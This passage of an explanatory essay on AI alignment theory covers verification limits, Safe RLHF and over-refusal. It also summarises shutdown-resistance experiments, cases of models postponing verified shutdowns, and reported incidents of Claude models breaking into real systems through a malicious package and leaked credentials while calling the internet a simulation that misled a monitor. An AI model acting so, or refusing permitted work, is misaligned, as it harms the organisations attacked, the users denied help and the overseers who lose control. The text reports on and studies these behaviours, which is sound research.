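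Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The definition compares the agents' expectations only with one another, so they can all agree on a mistaken estimate.

### Getting a trained system to pursue the function

A system trained on a good objective may still learn a different one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system performs competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

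Cross and colleagues study how close the AI's values must be to human values. The AI and the humans each give every state of the world a value from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that these values differ on at most a fraction β of the states. The AI then optimises the world with ever greater power. Its values are *catastrophic* if this optimisation drives expected human value to its lowest possible level for every optimisation method and every set of initial probabilities.

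In one example, an AI controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings, the last of which causes a crash. People assign the settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The AI agrees with people on the first three values but assigns 1 to the last, so it causes the crash.

If people consider no state perfect, catastrophic values can pass the test whenever β allows even one disagreement. A railway with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so the error rate would have to be below about one in a million to rule them out. If some states are perfect, the test can be looser, because catastrophic values must then rate every perfect state below 1 and give the worst state the top value. When a tenth of the states are perfect, an error rate of up to 10% still rules out catastrophic values if people assign at least three different values. In a continuous world, catastrophic values can pass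 however strict the test is, because the AI's values can have a very narrow spike at the worst state.

These theorems don't show how likely training is to produce such values. An AI that has learned from thousands of cases that crashes are bad would probably not make an exception for a particular crash, but an AI that searches hard for the best option will find an exception if there is one.

Cross and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as *quantilisers*, which choose at random from the options they rate highest instead of always taking the top one. Suppose the AI with 20 switches misjudges only the crash setting, which it wrongly ranks first. If it always took its top-ranked setting, a crash would be certain. If it picks uniformly from the top 1% of settings, the chance of a crash is about one in 10,000. The drawback is that the AI usually misses the best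 setting.

Nayebi's bound for prioritised safety scores is probably the strongest guarantee at this step, but it requires a limit on the largest error in the learned scores. No theorem shows that ordinary training ensures this.

### Checking the result

In the paper on prioritised safety scores, Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every AI and environment, whether the AI will ever do something catastrophic. For any computer program P, we can build an agent that takes a catastrophic action if P eventually stops, and otherwise does nothing. We could then use a perfect checker to determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

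*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs compute. But these results only rule out a method that works for every possible agent. We can easily prove, for example, that an agent that only prints "wait" will never start a software update. Melo and colleagues propose building alignment into the AI's architecture from the start, including a guarantee that it always halts.

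A time limit makes the problem decidable but not necessarily easy. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers neural networks four units wide that repeatedly process their own output. Without a limit on the number of rounds, even estimating the worst-case output is undecidable. With a limit, the problem is still *NP-hard*, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known one. It is harder still if the limit is written in digits, because a short number can then stand for an enormous number of rounds.

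For a limited number of steps, Nayebi claims the more optimistic result that a randomised program can efficiently decide whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero. This is hard to believe as stated. Suppose the environment gives the agent one of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs at random, and exactly one of them leads to a blackout. The chance of a blackout isn't zero, but even a billion test runs would almost certainly miss that input.

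The claim also conflicts with a result in Yao (2025), *The Alignment Trap*, that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is *coNP-complete*. This means one bad input is enough to prove a policy unsafe, but a fast general way to confirm safety would also solve a large class of problems that experts believe have no fast solution. The claim and Yao's result can both be true only if that belief is wrong.

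Testing can provide a weaker guarantee. If an assistant fails in at least 1% of cases, it has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million tests. The guarantee holds only if the tests resemble real use and the assistant doesn't behave differently during them.

### The case for provably safe systems

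Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people should build powerful AI systems together with mathematical proofs that the systems meet human requirements. Undecidability doesn't rule this out, because the builders can choose a system they are able to prove safe. A powerful AI could write a proof millions of lines long, and the builders wouldn't have to trust that AI, because a small, simple program could check the proof. For neural networks, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI tools could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

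Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such a proof covers only one fixed system. If the AI can rewrite its own code, no algorithm can always determine whether the next version will still be safe. A second AI powerful enough to supervise the first would raise the same problem.

One answer is to run a new version only if it comes with its own proof, although this means losing some safe improvements because nobody can find a proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that methods of this kind work, but says they must sacrifice generality, speed or the exactness of the guarantee. That sacrifice seems reasonable for a grid assistant, which rarely needs to rewrite itself. A company competing to build the most capable AI may be less willing to make it.

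A more serious objection is that a proof applies only to a model of the world. Engineers can prove that the assistant never sends a command to open two particular circuit breakers at once. To prove that it never causes a blackout, they would need an accurate model of the weather, the equipment, the repair crews and anyone who might attack the grid. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The help might look harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction, so its safety depends on facts that nobody yet knows.

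Großmann also points out that systems that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. Suppose two neighbouring regions each have an assistant with a proof that its region will be safe as long as the other region can supply emergency power. If a storm hits both regions, neither can help the other. Proofs are therefore most useful for narrow requirements on software and hardware, such as a switch that always cuts the assistant's access to the breakers.

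### Arguments that aligned superintelligence can exist

Some people doubt that an aligned superintelligence is possible even in principle. One nonconstructive argument against this view, from 2024, goes roughly as follows:

1. Instructions of limited length can bring about only finitely many states of the world.
2. One of those states is therefore at least as good, by human standards, as all the others.
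3. Some sequence of outputs leads to it.
4. A finite table can list these outputs, and a computer circuit can implement any finite table.
5. Nothing could do better than this circuit, so it counts as a superintelligence.

The last step is the weakest. A circuit that happens to produce the best result doesn't have to be more intelligent than people in any ordinary sense. Someone who believes that anything smarter than humans will destroy them could accept the first four steps and reply that the best reachable future contains no superintelligence. Answering this objection would require showing that the circuit also has the abilities that make superintelligence seem dangerous.

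Another objection is that a table can exist mathematically but be too large to build. A table with an entry for every possible 300-bit input needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The argument also describes a final state, whereas people care about how life goes along the way. Replacing states with whole histories would fix this problem.

A simpler and more convincing argument is that a very capable AI should also be able to do nothing, so there could be an AI that is able to outperform people at everything but always chooses not to act. It would not cause a catastrophe, but it would be as useless as the AI that is indifferent between all lotteries, and it would fail any definition of alignment that requires it to share strict human preferences.

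A third argument comes closer to describing how to build such a system. It assumes that for every person there is a machine that imitates them so well that no detector, even one with enormous computing power, could tell the two apart over a year or so of ordinary life. A large organisation of these machines could then do superhuman work while being as trustworthy as the people they imitate. But this assumes that the hardest parts of learning and checking are already solved, and a year of ordinary life reveals little about how a machine, or a person, would behave with great power.

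All three arguments are against a very strong claim, that no possible superintelligence is safe. A single example is enough to refute it, even one that is useless or impossible to build. A compatibility theorem likewise refutes the claim that human preferences and safety can never fit into one utility function. Both refutations are real achievements, but neither gives any reason to expect that the next system a company trains will be such an example.

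### Arguments that alignment is impossible

Yao's argument that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction would also rule out machine learning that already works. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task. Yao argues that teaching an AI a safety rule would require examples covering every case, which would amount to listing the rules. But programs learn to recognise cats from a limited number of examples, even though nobody can list every picture of a cat. An engineer can also recognise a dangerous plan without listing all dangerous plans.

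Yao supports the argument with several theorems. One states that safe neural networks have *measure zero* among all networks, so a randomly chosen network would have no chance of being safe. In the proof sketch, Yao claims that some tiny change can always make a safe network unsafe. This is false for a network that outputs "wait" by a wide margin on every input in a bounded range, because it still outputs "wait" after any sufficiently small change to its weights. These nearby networks are safe too, and together they have positive volume.

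The sketch also wrongly assumes that a set containing no solid region has measure zero. The irrational numbers contain no interval, yet they make up the full length of the number line. In Yao's experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing harm. This standard is looser than the theorem's, but the result hardly supports the claim that safe policies are impossible to find.

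Another theorem gives the share of policies that are safe when only one is. With two yes-or-no inputs, there are 16 possible policies, so the share is 1 in 16, and it shrinks extremely fast as inputs are added. If safety instead forbids an action in one situation, half of all policies are safe, however many inputs there are. We can't infer much about training from either figure, because training doesn't choose policies at random.

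The theorem on checking is much stronger. Yao says that it still holds when some errors are allowed, but only if the permitted error rate is below the smallest possible rate above zero. A policy that meets this limit makes no errors, so the condition is the same as allowing none. Großmann more carefully describes such hardness results as worst-case results, which don't show that every restricted system is hard to check.

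Yao replies that we should consider the worst case, because a capable AI with bad goals will look for the rare situations that its testers missed. This is a good reason not to rely on random tests. Yao also calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, would fail about once every 11.6 days.

The theorem shows only that no efficient method is likely to work for every policy. The fact that some policies are hard to check doesn't mean a developer will build one, just as a proof that an aligned superintelligence can exist doesn't mean a developer will build it. Yao suggests three ways forward, including limiting AI systems to designs that people can verify, which would make no sense if safety were logically impossible.

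## What trained models show about meeting both demands

Language model developers already try to make their models both *helpful*, giving users what they want, and *harmless*, avoiding answers that could hurt someone. These goals are defined less precisely than those in a compatibility theorem, but they conflict in a similar way, since the most helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the most harmful.

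### One score or two

The simplest way to train a model to be both helpful and safe is to ask people which of two answers is better overall and fit one reward model to their choices. Each person then has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people do this differently. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that workers agreed about 62% of the time on overall comparisons, compared with 69% when they judged only helpfulness and 67% when they judged only safety.

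Another approach collects separate judgements but combines them into one training target. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes one such method, BFPO, in which the target is how strongly the model should prefer the more helpful of two answers. With one choice of constants, the target is 1 if only the more helpful answer is safe, 0.5 if both are safe, −0.5 if neither is, and −1 if only the less helpful one is. A negative target means the model should prefer the less helpful answer. The target always favours a safe answer over an unsafe one, but by a finite margin, so the method is closer to a finite penalty than to lexical safety.

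Safe RLHF (the letters stand for "reinforcement learning from human feedback") keeps the two judgements apart throughout training:

1. Workers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it passes all of them. They then compare pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. The researchers fit a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a *cost model* to the safety judgements. A positive cost means that the cost model classes the answer as harmful.
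3. They train the language model to earn the highest average reward it can while keeping its average cost within a limit.
4. To enforce the limit, they subtract λ times the cost from the reward. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the grid assistant can answer requests for a faster repair boldly, with reward 5 and cost 3, or carefully, with reward 3 and cost −1. The average cost must not exceed zero. When λ is 0.2, the bold answer scores 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 and the careful one scores 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, so training favours bold answers. This pushes the average cost above zero, which makes λ rise. Once λ passes 0.5, the careful answer scores higher, the average cost drops below zero, and λ falls again. The best policy within the limit answers boldly a quarter of the time, for an average cost of zero and an average reward of 3.5.

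As with constrained decision processes in general, no fixed weight singles out this mix. With a moving multiplier, training can stay close to the mix but can also keep overshooting it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes updates that damp these oscillations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty.

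Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's helpfulness score from human evaluators also rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the evaluators would find its answers more helpful than the original model's about 89% of the time.

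Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 brought smaller improvements than the moving multiplier.

These results show that a model can become safer and more helpful at the same time, but Alpaca-7B had a lot of room for improvement. It gave harmful answers half the time, so it was far from the point where making a model safer requires making it less helpful.

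### What a limit on average cost allows

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. In the example above, the assistant meets this limit exactly, even though a quarter of the time it gives an answer that the cost model classes as harmful. Very safe answers can also offset a terrible one. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within the limit.

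This limit on average cost is weaker than all four versions of catastrophe avoidance considered earlier. The cost is a score, not a probability, so the limit isn't a threshold constraint. It doesn't even keep catastrophes out of the top rank. When the average cost is comfortably within the limit, λ shrinks towards zero and training rewards almost nothing but helpfulness. Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the goals with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer scores higher than a refusal on helpfulness, so it also gets the higher total score if λ is small enough.

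The limit also applies only to cost as the cost model measures it. The version that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.83% of test answers as safe or harmful, getting about one in seven wrong. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes both its reward and its cost scores from Dai and colleagues' models.

Later methods tighten the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) returns to judging each answer separately, and counts it as safe only if its cost is at most zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time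 Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so a good average can't make up for a few terrible answers. None of these methods helps when the cost model gives a harmful answer a low cost.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request stays within any limit on harmful output, so developers also measure how often their models refuse harmless requests. Models that comply with fewer harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones. On coding requests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than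 other recent Claude models.

Some of the caution comes from outside the model. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic adds classifiers that block risky requests about biology and cybersecurity, and accepts that they will block some legitimate ones too. The effect on users can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators found the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, because it flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then took over. Like the threshold constraint, a separate classifier rules options out whatever their value, so the model doesn't need a utility function that captures the rule.

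Other changes have improved both measures. Training a model either to answer or to refuse works badly when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display and could be planning a celebration or building explosives. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible while keeping its answers within safety limits, and reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training. Part of the earlier trade-off therefore came from giving the model only two options, since a general explanation can be safer than full instructions and more useful than a refusal.

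### When a task conflicts with an order to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested what models do when they cannot both finish a task and allow a shutdown. In Thorstad's account, 13 leading models had to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to call up each one. Partway through, the models received a warning that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, still reached later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

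At that point, the models had instructions to solve the problems but none to allow the shutdown. Adding an instruction to allow it to the user's message cut resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when given a clearer instruction to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate dropped to 2% when the message gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's message.

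Thorstad gives several reasons for caution. The experiment used a single task in which nobody would be harmed, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining that complying meant continuing to use the command for the next problem. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from ambiguous instructions. Ambiguity is still a problem for an electricity company, whose staff may not word an emergency order carefully.

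*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in more varied situations. The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, including 50 sessions with real developers, cut each off at various points and inserted one of six requests to stop. The model could check the request's digital signature before responding. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the highest rate of non-compliance was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the three sets of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

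The signature check made a big difference. In an earlier version of the tests without it, Fable 5's rate on the same tasks was 23% instead of zero, and Qwen's was 47.5%. Ignoring an unsigned request can be sensible, because an attacker could have planted it. When Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Fable 5 in only one. If a model can't tell real requests from planted ones, "stop" and "carry on" apply to the same situation and cancel out exactly as in the compatibility condition. A signature makes the two situations different, so one system can satisfy both demands.

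Confirming that a request is genuine doesn't ensure that a model will comply with it. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the request. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because the model hadn't yet submitted a finished fix. When another order to stop mentioned that the budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi K3 treated the order as a reason to hurry.

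Fable 5 never resisted shutdown in its 3,000 tests on the developer sessions. Because it is also a useful programmer, this is direct evidence that one system can do its job and accept shutdown in the cases tested, although it doesn't show that the system's choices fit a single utility function. If the tests were independent, they would rule out a failure rate above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But they come from only 50 sessions, so if resistance depends mainly on the session, they can only rule out resistance in more than about 6% of sessions.

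The tests also miss some kinds of resistance. Biyani and colleagues note that a model would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models rated how likely each transcript was to be a test. Transcripts based on standard benchmarks had average scores of about 0.95 or higher. The developer sessions scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use, so the results from the developer sessions are probably a better guide to ordinary behaviour.

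### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find a secret on a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. A computer that installed the package leaked credentials, which the model then used to enter a security company's database.

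The models had a clear task, but none of their instructions listed which systems were off limits. Anthropic replayed parts of one incident to see what would have stopped Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the original conditions, the model acted against the company's system in about 69% of replays. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but stating the missing constraint worked. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.

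Mythos 5 was harder to stop. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real, and it stopped only when Anthropic made the evidence unmistakable. In simulated versions of the exercise, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right that the environment was fake.

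Anthropic probably made Mythos 5 worse by trying to make it more usable. It had trained one version on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. There was weak evidence that this training made the model lazy, and employees found a version without it much more usable, so Anthropic released that version. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake and no longer thinks the training was a major cause of laziness. The conflict between safety and usefulness that influenced the release was at least partly an illusion.

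The incidents also show how a learned measure of safety can fail. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the actions as allowed. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half of them. If such reasoning also led a cost model to score unsafe actions as safe, a limit on average cost would not reveal the error.

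Anthropic's checks before release missed the problem. They never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Results from one kind of test also don't carry over reliably to another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out of its restricted environment in simulated coding tasks, yet it took severely harmful actions in a third of the simulated security exercises. When Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, it found no further incidents as serious as the four. Failures that depend on such an unusual combination of circumstances are unlikely to turn up in a few thousand tests. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.
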